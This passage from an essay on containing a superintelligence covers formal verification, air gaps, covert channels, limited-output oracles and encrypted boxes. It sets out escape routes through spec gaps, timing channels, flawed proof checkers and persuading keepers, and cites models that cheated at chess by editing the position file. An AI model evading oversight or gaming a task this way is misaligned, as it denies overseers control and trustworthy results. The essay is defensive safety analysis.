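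A superintelligence would be good at noticing such mistakes. Each of the two failures turned a task with a very low ceiling into one with hardly any ceiling, and the people who relied on the cipher could not see either change.

### Losing a won position

Chess shows how much a ceiling's value depends on how well the defender plays. In a LessWrong comment, Azulay says he could beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, if it started without its queen. He offers this as an imperfect but hopeful analogy for safeguards, which might give people enough of an advantage to beat a superintelligence.

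The analogy is right that a big enough advantage can outweigh a big difference in skill. Nobody doubts that perfect play would win with an extra queen, but a player can still fail to win from a winning position. In 1977 the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat a computer with a king and queen against a king and rook. Computers had already solved this ending, and the queen wins from almost every starting position. The computer defended perfectly, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the ending, he tried again and succeeded on the last permitted move.

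If a player in a winning position has a 1 percent chance of throwing the win away on each move, he will keep it for 60 moves only about 55 percent of the time. A stronger opponent will also keep setting problems that make mistakes more likely. To show how small advantages add up over a series of games, Branwen calculates from chess ratings that the program Komodo would win about 94 percent of its games against Magnus Carlsen, but 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A player with an extra queen can make several mistakes and still win, but there is no such margin in a container where one mistake is final.

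Browne could have won every time by looking up each move in the computer's table. For tic-tac-toe the table is short enough to memorize, and a child who has learned it can hold a superintelligence to a draw. The keepers should therefore prefer ceilings that require them only to follow a simple procedure that a person or a small machine can carry out without judgment. Tossing coins and locking the result in a safe is nearly as simple as playing tic-tac-toe. Debating with a superintelligence about whether to release it is more like playing Browne's ending without the table, except that nobody knows whether the keepers' position is a winning one.

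The ceiling also applies only if the players follow the rules. A proof that checkers is a draw does not protect against an opponent who can move the pieces between turns. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI, reported in 2025 that some AI models, when told to win against a strong chess program, edited the file that stored the position.

### What a whole container can inherit

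*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence does not by itself imply a quick way past every barrier. The system would have to find a flaw, get the information and means to exploit it, and finish before anyone responds. Whether it can do so depends on the container's design. The keepers can therefore put a ceiling in several places, though some parts of a container suit one much better than others.

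| Part of the container | Is there a ceiling? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random passwords, keys and tripwire positions | Yes, proven | Good randomness, secrecy and a limit on guesses |
| Messages between keepers under a one-time pad | Yes, proven | Never reusing the key |
| Stored data under an ordinary cipher | Probably | No shortcut exists, and the key stays secret |
| Calculations the system can do | Yes, from physics | Control of its hardware, power and running time |
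| Information in the approved output | Yes, proven | No other channel is open |
| Predicting what a keeper will do | Partly | How chaotic people are, and whether the system gets replies |
| Persuading a keeper | None known | |
| Finding flaws in the container's software | None, if a usable flaw exists | |

Keepers can work out exactly when the whole container inherits a ceiling. To leave by a particular route, the system has to complete every step on it, so its chance of doing so is no higher than the lowest ceiling on any of those steps. Call this *c*₁ for the first route, *c*₂ for the second and so on, and set it to 1 for a route with no ceiling. Let *u* be the chance that the system escapes by a route the keepers haven't listed, or because a condition behind one of the ceilings turns out to be false. Then

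P(escape) ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_*m* + *u*

If each of 100 listed routes has a step with at most a one in a billion chance of success, together they add at most one in 10 million to the risk. A single route without such a step pushes the sum above 1, and the formula then gives no useful bound on the risk.

This calculation, unlike the ones for layered defenses, doesn't assume that failures are independent. It also stays valid if the keepers have badly underestimated the system, which was the most worrying reason ordinary layers might fail together. In these respects, one step with a proven ceiling is better than many layers that only look hard to breach.

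But *u* has no ceiling. The keepers can reduce it by making the container small and checking their assumptions, but they can't use a theorem about ciphers to work out how much they have reduced it. The Debian keys and the reused Soviet pads both belong in *u*, because in each case the mathematics was sound but a condition it relied on was false.

Most of the listed routes are also a problem because they pass through software. If some string would subvert the display program in the locked room, the system may be able to work it out from the program's code, so the enormous number of possible strings does not set a ceiling. The keepers could remove the route or put a step with a ceiling behind it. Otherwise, they need to prove that no such string exists.

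## What formal verification can and cannot guarantee

Formal verification can show, at least in principle, that no string subverts the display program, because a proof that the program meets its specification covers every input. Keepers can't show this by testing, because there are far too many strings to try. If the program is verified, no attacker, however intelligent, will find a string that subverts it unless an assumption is false or the specification leaves something out.

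### A proof about a very small program

Suppose the keepers of the locked room replace the display program with a tiny one. The screen has 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15, which start blank. The program uses a counter, *i*.

```
i = 0
while i < 16 and the message has another character:
    take the next character
    if it is A, B, C or D, write it in cell i
    i = i + 1
```

The keepers' specification is that, for every message, the program stops, writes only in cells 0 to 15, and writes only A, B, C or D. They want to prove that the program meets it, assuming that the processor carries out the instructions correctly and that nothing except the program changes *i*.

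The counter *i* starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. The program writes in cell *i* only after checking that *i* is less than 16, so every write lands in cells 0 to 15. It checks each character before writing it, so only the four letters appear. Each pass adds 1 to *i*, so the program stops after at most 16 passes. None of these steps depends on the particular message, so they hold for every message, including any that a superintelligence might compose, however long it thinks.

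Suppose a programmer had typed "*i* is at most 16" instead. The program could then write outside the screen when given a message of 17 characters. Testers who tried only short messages would miss this, but the proof would fail at the step that needs *i* to be below 16. The defender finds the flaw without thinking of a message that triggers it, and once the proof succeeds, there is no such message for an attacker to find.

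The specification may still be wrong, even if the program provably does what it requires. If the keepers wanted a single multiple-choice answer, they should have allowed one cell instead of sixteen. Sixteen cells with five possible contents each give 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, possible displays, which is 37 bits of output instead of 2.3.

### The seL4 kernel

A real container needs much more software than this, beginning with an operating system. The kernel is the part of the operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. It keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can undo every protection above it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a proof about a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few essential functions. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

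They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel should do, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code. They proved that each specification allows everything the next level down can do, so the C code never does anything that the abstract specification forbids. In the process, they proved over 150 invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the kernel does, just as *i* never exceeds 16 in the small program.

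The proof suits containment because Klein and colleagues let programs running on the kernel do anything with the memory they can reach. The theorem therefore covers all possible behaviors, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious", and keepers who rely on it don't need to know how intelligent a program is or what its goals are.

The proof covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and none of its 600 lines of assembly code. It was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Some of that work produced reusable tools, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

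Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. The verification found another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or created vulnerabilities.

Every later change requires more proof. One small new request to the kernel took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. A larger set of features, including interrupts, took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. This extra work is another reason to freeze a container before using it.

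The developers have since extended the proofs, which on some processors now cover the machine code that the compiler produces and show that a program can't change another's data or learn its secrets without permission. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own count, but it fits what outside researchers have found in other verified software.

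### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. Several matter more for a contained superintelligence than for an ordinary program.

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The remaining assembly code is correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data).
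- About 1,200 lines of boot code have put the kernel in a correct starting state.
- No device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly, without going through the processor. Drivers for devices that can do this need their own proofs.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every path that information could take. The developers know that it doesn't, because it leaves out timing.

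Timing channels are hard to close with software alone. One program can slow another down by filling a shared cache, and the second can read a message from the delays. A kernel can close some of these channels by clearing the caches when it switches programs, but researchers have found processors with no instruction for clearing all the relevant parts.

The assumption about devices is an obstacle to running a superintelligence directly on seL4. Large AI models run on many specialized processors that access memory directly, and people have found defects in seL4's unverified multicore version. The keepers could avoid the problem by putting the verified kernel on a small, separate computer with a single processor, and passing every answer through it. The proof would then cover the gate through which the answers leave, and the machine behind the gate could be as complicated as the AI requires.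 (The gate would do nothing about signals that leave the big machine by another route.)

### Two hunts for bugs in verified software

Two groups of researchers have tried to break verified software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs, translated each one with several compilers, and compared the results. If two versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

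One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof of correctness for much of its code. The researchers found six bugs in a part of its front section that the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because the formal model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. They also found a handful of crashes. But they found no bugs in CompCert's middle section, which rewrites programs to run faster, despite spending about six years of processor time on the search. The corresponding sections of GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, had 49 and 75 known bugs.

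*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found over more than eight months in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. None of the bugs were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right.

| Where the bugs were | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
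|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code around it | 6 | 11 |
| Specification or model of the machine | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | Not studied | 3 |

The CompCert column leaves out the crashes. Four systems are a small sample, and neither group could prove that it had found every failure. Still, in both studies the proofs held where they applied, and the failures occurred at the boundaries of what the proofs covered.

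In the distributed systems, all the bugs were in interface code and specifications that typically ran to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing just these parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

One of the bugs closely resembles the odd string in the display program. A user could put a line break and an extra command inside the name of a data item, and the unverified code would pass the command on as a separate request. The verified code then handled that request correctly, but users still got wrong answers.

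### Which gaps a superintelligence could use

When defenders add up the risk of escape by each route, a formal proof lets them set the upper bound to zero for the routes it covers. The remaining risk comes from the specification, the hardware, the unverified code and the proof checker.

The specification is the most exposed of these, because the system can exploit an omission without breaking anything. In the small program, it can use all 16 cells. Keepers can reduce the danger by writing short specifications, but even careful experts can fail to ask for a property they don't know they need. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) gives the example of processors that guess which instructions come next and start on them early. Designers did this for speed, and researchers discovered only later that the guesses change how long a program takes in ways that can reveal secrets.

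A system can exploit a false assumption about its hardware if its own calculations can trigger the error. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading certain rows can flip bits in neighboring rows. Böhme also describes a 2023 flaw in certain AMD processors that leaked data between programs that should have been isolated, if a few particular operations happened within a precise window of time. A proof about the source code would not have prevented the leak. A rare fault that the system can neither cause nor detect is much less useful to it.

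Unverified code matters most if the system's messages reach it. A flaw in a driver that handles every message is an obvious target, while a flaw in boot code that runs before the system starts is harder to exploit unless the system can affect the next restart.

A flaw in the proof checker is more dangerous if the contained system writes the proofs. If people verify the container before the system exists, the flaw could hide a mistake in the container, but only one that was already there by accident. A system that writes proofs for its keepers can search for an invalid proof that the checker accepts. A flaw that almost never matters among honest mathematicians could therefore let the system escape.

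Böhme concludes that nobody can guarantee that any software system is free of security flaws, since an attacker "can always exploit" unknown requirements and differences between the formal model and the actual machine. His examples show that such gaps are common, but not that every system has one that an attacker can exploit. He advises measuring security by the cost of an attack, and responding to each successful attack by blocking the most general version of it. An unclaimed reward for breaking a system can show that an attack would cost at least as much as the reward, but only for human attackers, not for a superintelligence.

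### The theorem that containment is incomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. This seems to rule out any formal guarantee of containment.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were a harm checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always correctly determined whether running program *R* on input *D* would cause harm.

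1. Take any program *T* and input *I*.
2. Build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, carries out a harmful action.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops.
4. Ask the harm checker about the new program. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops.

The harm checker would therefore solve Turing's problem for every program, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

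The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. It doesn't prevent keepers from proving that one particular container is sound, just as Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that the 16-cell program stops, which the argument above did in a few sentences. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people can predict whether some programs will halt.

Containing a program also doesn't require predicting what it will do. The seL4 theorem holds for all programs that run on the kernel, including ones whose behavior nobody can predict. The 16-cell program limits the output to four letters without examining the system's plans. The impossibility proof even relies on containment of this kind, because step 3 requires that running *T* causes no harm by itself. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the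 proof, is isolated from the external world.

The stronger conclusion depends partly on a strict definition of containment, under which the controller must block the program when there is reason to predict harm and allow it otherwise. A controller that blocks everything is easy to build and never lets harm through, but it fails the second requirement. A controller that allows only programs with a valid proof of safety also fails it, because it will block some harmless programs that nobody has proved safe, but keepers can accept mistakes of this kind.

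Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs and a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the superintelligence itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone could verify the small computer that limits its answers. Their theorem does mean that keepers can't have an automatic censor that reads any plan or program the system proposes and, in every case, approves it only if it is harmless and rejects it otherwise.

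### The case for provably safe systems

Some researchers want to prove much more than the soundness of a container. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a superintelligence, since it can't do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety rules. Drones, DNA synthesis laboratories and AI chip factories would have similar locks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AI would generally extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof, because the networks themselves look too messy to verify.

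They argue in part that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find. This is true in a sense for a computer with a finite number of states, because if no state violates the property, a list that checks every state would be a proof. But the list might be too long for anyone to write down. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody ever finds a proof, and failing to find one does not show that an escape route exists.

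They also say it is "quite easy" to write a specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That rule is easy to write in English, but a formal version has to define every way of getting in. The abstract specification of the seL4 microkernel alone takes about 4,900 lines.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it violates it. The specification could range from a few limited, handwritten rules to a complete account of everything humans want. A container needs a specification near the limited end of that range.

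Critics doubt that anyone could build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols, so at best they give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. He thought that the threats people most fear, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. He also objected that a proof can't accompany a physical machine as it can code, because someone has to inspect the machine to check that it matches the proof. Yampolskiy quotes a similar doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

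Dalrymple and colleagues concede some of this. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. But they reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps still gives

P(specification holds) ≥ (1 − *ε*)^*n*

The bound is valid, but it weakens quickly as steps accumulate. With one step a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability of no error falls below 50 percent in about eight days. To keep it at 99 percent for a year, the chance of error per step would have to be about 1 in 3 billion.

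Proponents of formal verification argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't seem to follow. An AI needs only one plan that works, and can correct its course as it goes, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might try, so the attacker-defender asymmetry applies to the world model too. Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a formal model at least makes people write them down.

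Dickson's objections are strongest against proofs that an AI will never cause harm. A container is easier to verify because its builders choose what goes into it and can leave out anything they can't model. They still need to describe a few physical things correctly, such as which wires leave the room and whether the processor works as documented.

### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 proof took twenty person-years for 7,500 lines of code, which explains why so little software has a proof. The comparison with conventional quality checks is harder to judge because estimates of their cost differ. Klein and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for a demanding kind of security certification, which would come to $87 million for seL4. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives $1,000 a line.

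In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon do most of the work of formal verification. Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of candidates, and AI had already improved at similar searches. The search gets much easier if the AI can divide a theorem into parts and prove them separately. If a proof of length *n* takes 2^*n* attempts, one of length 40 takes about a trillion, but two separate halves of length 20 take about two million in total.

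Progress since then has been fast on small tasks. In the 2025 paper *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and 27 percent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. On simpler tasks that required only verification in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

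For tasks like these, a model can now write proofs that used to take experts hours. The results don't show how much work it would take to verify a new kernel, because the benchmark supplied the specifications and its tasks were far smaller than seL4. Most of the effort in the first stage of seL4's proof went into invariants that had to hold across the whole kernel. Automating proofs also doesn't make it easier to find out whether a specification is what people want, or whether a chip matches its formal model.

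If a superintelligence offers a proof that the container is sound, the keepers don't need to trust the superintelligence or understand the proof. They only need to check each step, which a very simple program can do. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one with 300 lines of code. Finding the proof may take superhuman ability, so this is a rare case in which the weaker side has the easier task.

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. A superintelligence's keepers should also write the specification themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to help people with that step, which would be risky if the helper is the system to be contained, because it could leave out the one property that matters. The keepers must also check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, since anything can be proved from a false one.

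The tools that check a proof have to be as reliable as its logic. Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could cause a verification tool to approve incorrect programs. One was caused by incompatible software libraries and the other by an interruption at the wrong moment. Keepers can run several independently written checkers on separate machines, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them.

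A program from an untrusted author needs a stricter specification than one from an honest programmer. Many programs can meet the same specification. An honest programmer will usually choose a sensible one, but a hostile system can choose the one that does the most damage while meeting every written requirement. For example, it could write a display program that shows only the permitted letters but signals to a nearby device through the delays between them. It is safer for the keepers to write the program themselves and ask the system only for a proof that it meets the specification. The proof also comes from the system, and a file of 200,000 lines could hide a great deal of information, so they should check it on an isolated machine, read only whether it passed, and destroy it.

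## Physical isolation and the need for output

Keepers who check a suspicious proof on an isolated machine can also air-gap the superintelligence itself. Without a network connection, it can't contact a server or copy itself onto a rented computer, and nobody can reach it over the internet. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 all went through internet connections, so an air gap would have blocked them.

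The air gap has to surround much more than one computer. Babcock and colleagues expect such a system to need many connected computers in a data center. Disconnecting a data center from the internet leaves its other links to the outside, including suppliers, technicians and a large electricity supply.

| What the air gap leaves | Why it matters | What the keepers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity use varies with the work the machine does | Generate power on site and restrict who sees the records |
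| Emissions | Running electronics give off heat and radiation | Shield the building and keep receivers away |
| Maintenance | Technicians carry drives and tools in and out | Destroy whatever has been inside |
| Supply of parts | Someone may tamper with a part before delivery | Inspect parts and buy from several suppliers |
| People | A keeper may release the system by mistake, under persuasion or for a cause | Screen and train a small staff |
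| Approved output | Keepers read the answers and act on them | Restrict the possible answers |

Only a few people need to deal with the system directly, so its keepers can choose and train them carefully. Babcock and colleagues worry more about people who don't know they are involved. A message from the system might reach someone outside the trained group, for instance through a chart of power use, and that person may not realize that even plugging in a device is dangerous.

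### Stuxnet

The standard example of a crossed air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. People had carried it in on removable drives, probably without knowing it. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

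Stuxnet shows that an air gap is incomplete if people regularly carry drives across it. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence could get out. The attackers were outside the plant, with government resources and detailed knowledge of its equipment. They could also prepare for years in private, which a contained system can't do.

It is simpler to stop things from leaving a facility than to stop them from entering. Stuxnet's makers had to get code into a plant, and a plant that needs software updates can't easily keep everything out. The keepers of a superintelligence mainly have to stop things from leaving, so they can let a new drive in and shred it afterwards. But almost any connected computer might do for a system trying to get out, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to reach a particular set of machines.

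Copies of Stuxnet also turned up on tens of thousands of computers elsewhere. Accounts differ on whether they came from the plant itself or from Iranian companies that the worm infected first. If they came from the plant, their spread is a closer parallel to a superintelligence escaping isolation than the attack on the plant was.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic analysis of how an isolated program can still send messages. A customer gives private data to someone else's program, whose owner wants the data. To confine the program, the customer has to run it so that it can pass information only to him. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong results, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

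Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds.

- Storage channels are places where the confined program can write something that another program later reads, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels carry information that has to leave anyway. The owner must receive a copy of the bill for the program's services, for example, and the program could hide some of the customer's data in the amount.
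- Covert channels, which were never meant to carry information, include the delays that other programs notice when one program works the computer harder.

Total isolation, under which a confined program never calls another program, is the obvious remedy, but Lampson thought it impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He proposed that a confined program should call only programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. He added a rule called masking, under which the customer decides in advance what goes into each legitimate or covert channel, such as the size of the bill, and the operating system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down.

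Computer scientists often describe covert channels as the hardest of the three to close. Lampson called enforcement "conceptually straightforward" but warned that it might be expensive. He was less confident about finding the channels, since he saw no rigorous way to list them all in even a moderately complex system. Steven Lipner made a stronger claim in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert channels would slow the computer unreasonably. To stop programs from signaling through delays, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity, and Lipner doubted this was possible when users also have clocks on the wall.

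Keepers can wait, so they can release every answer at noon, however early the system finishes. The reader then learns nothing from how long the system worked. But keepers can't mask a channel they haven't thought of, and nobody can calculate a ceiling for such unlisted routes.

Keepers can also accept a small leak and limit its capacity. Lampson pointed out that a program can get a message through any noisy channel if its effect on the system is not exactly zero, although the message may travel very slowly. If a receiver reads each yes-or-no signal correctly with probability *p*, and errors are equally likely in both directions, each signal carries at most

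*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A receiver that is right 51 percent of the time gets about 0.0003 bits from each signal. At one signal a second, that comes to 25 bits a day, or about 9,100 bits a year, enough for 1,100 characters of text. A leak that is almost harmless during a one-week test could therefore carry a set of instructions if containment lasts for years.

Researchers have shown repeatedly that isolated computers can leak data through physical side effects of their operation, but a receiver has to be within range and able to decode the signal. Lampson's program has an owner waiting for the data, whereas a contained superintelligence has no such receiver unless it can recruit one. Another copy of the same model, running outside on an ordinary connected computer, might act as the receiver without being recruited, so keepers should be especially careful not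 to run one nearby.

### An answer of *b* bits

In Lampson's confinement problem, the customer can safely read the program's results, and the danger is that the program will leak information to someone else. With a superintelligence, the person reading the results is the one most at risk. Its keepers could remove that risk by never reading its output, but then the system would be useless to them.

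Anything more useful lets the system choose what to send, because an answer of *b* bits can be any of 2^*b* messages.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages | What the keepers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | Both messages in advance |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | Every message in advance |
| A machine's verdict on a proof | 1 | 2 | Whether the proof is valid |
| A text of 8,192 characters | 65,536 | 2^65,536 | Only the text they receive |
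| A 10-megabyte design | 80 million | 2^80,000,000 | Some of what the design does |

With 10 bits of output, a keeper who spends a minute on each possible message can think through all of them in 17 hours. With 20 bits it would take about two years of nonstop work, and with 40 bits about two million years.

A checkable answer gives the system less freedom than its length suggests. Suppose the keepers ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. The reply has hundreds of digits, but only one pair of factors is correct, and a simple program can multiply them to check. If the program also puts the smaller factor first and discards incorrect replies, the system can choose only whether to answer. If a different question had 1,024 replies that would pass the test, choosing among them would give the system another ten bits of influence.

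A long design for a medicine or a factory is the hardest case. As it can with a program written to a specification, a hostile system can choose the most harmful design that passes the keepers' tests. The keepers then build it, so the system's text output affects the physical world.

The number of bits the system can output limits how precisely it can steer its keepers, but not how much harm it can do. If they ask which of two vaccines to give an entire country, and one is deadly, a single bit is enough to choose it. Keepers can limit this risk by asking only questions for which either answer would be acceptable.

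Even one yes-or-no answer a day adds up to about 3,650 bits over ten years. The Arecibo message, a picture that astronomers sent by radio in 1974, described human beings, DNA and the solar system in only 1,679 bits.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes having isolated superintelligences check each other's proofs that they share human values, and releasing those that pass. People read nothing during the checking, but the protocol's final output is a released superintelligence, which is a much larger output than any text.

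### Question-answering systems

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines several ways to control an oracle and finds considerable problems even with this narrow design. The restriction protects people from anything the system might do directly, but the system could still use its answers to influence what they do.

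Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) address that problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to free the oracle and the oracle can find it. If escape brings more reward than anything else, the oracle will give that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that would prevent this.

In the counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. If no such erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. Let *F* be the quantity that the keepers ask about, *o* the oracle's answer, and *I* a number that is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

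reward = −*I* × (*F* − *o*)²

The oracle can improve its expected reward only by being accurate when nobody reads the answer. Tricking readers does not increase the reward, which is already fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* if the prediction stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the result because investors reacted to it. A company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but its published predictions stayed wrong, as intended. A network trained to make accurate published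 predictions would have predicted 10.5, and the company would then have earned 10.5.

For some questions, people want the oracle to ignore the effect of its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where a good prediction is one that people then prevent from coming true. It also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so the keepers never have to give up a real answer.

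The counterfactual oracle can give long answers, but only to questions that a machine can score. To ask whether a treatment works, the keepers must be prepared to test it whenever the answer is erased. They must also protect the scoring system from manipulation and avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, or the first might base its answer on what people learn from the second. Above all, the design works only if the oracle cares about the intended reward. The design removes a motive for manipulation but adds no barrier, so it offers little protection against a system that developed some other goal in training and wants to get out to pursue it.

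The safety of a low-bandwidth oracle depends less on its motives. The oracle chooses from a list of permitted answers, which its keepers keep shorter than the shortest message they consider dangerous. That length is a guess, and answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who trust messages of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each. The two oracles could cooperate to produce a harmful ten-bit message. Splitting the answer is safe only if the keepers can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. A single oracle that cares about its reward over many questions raises the same problem, so it has to care only about the reward for its current answer.

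Because people always read these answers, an answer can also change the outcome it predicts. If the oracle names a stock that will rise, buyers may push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

### Running the system under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. In a simple case, the owner of two numbers, 5 and 7, wants a clerk to add them without learning either. The owner adds a secret number to each, say 30 and 40, and gives the clerk 35 and 47. The clerk returns 82, and the owner subtracts 70 to get 12. A fully homomorphic scheme extends this from addition to any calculation. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009.

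The following year, Paul Christiano, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, suggested using such a scheme to contain an AI. In his example, the keepers want a dangerous AI to design a friendly one.

1. The keepers encrypt the AI and run it on a machine that doesn't have the secret key.
2. The AI writes its answer, which is also encrypted.
3. The keepers destroy the AI.
4. A program tests the answer while it is still encrypted, and the keepers decrypt only the verdict, a single bit.
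5. If the answer passes, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

This encryption scheme protects against far more than an air gap does. If the machine's power use or radiation depended on the AI's thoughts in a way that some practical calculation could detect, someone could use that difference to tell one encrypted program from another, which the encryption is supposed to make impossible. The scheme therefore masks, in Lampson's sense, both the known channels and the ones nobody has listed.

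It assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved. It also needs the key to stay secret, and Christiano warns that computations with the key may leak it as radiation. A December 2023 post, *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, proposes a scheme that would avoid the unproven assumption but needs a quantum computer. The post still puts the chance that a superintelligence could find a flaw in the finished box at about 95 percent, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it. That number is a guess, but the reason for it is sound, since a proof of secrecy doesn't cover the physical machine. During the Second World War, a Bell Labs researcher accidentally discovered that an American cipher machine gave off radio signals that revealed its messages, even though it used one-time pads.

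Speed is another obstacle. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) explains that the encryption replaces ordinary arithmetic with operations on large polynomials, whose coefficients can be thousands of bits long. There has been progress, though. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that runs all 32 layers of a small language model on one graphics processor, for an input of 128 tokens. That system encrypts the user's question, whereas Christiano's scheme also encrypts the AI. A superintelligence would presumably be much larger than this model, too.

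Even a perfect cryptographic box leaves the problem of the AI's output. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a defender of the scheme says its weak point is the friendliness test, not the quarantine. One critic thinks people are very unlikely to learn how to verify a finished AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence before they can build a friendly AI themselves. This seems right for verifying friendliness, which nobody can yet define formally, but much less so for verifying a mathematical theorem. The scheme is therefore most convincing when the keepers need only a narrow answer.

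### Where isolation moves the asymmetry

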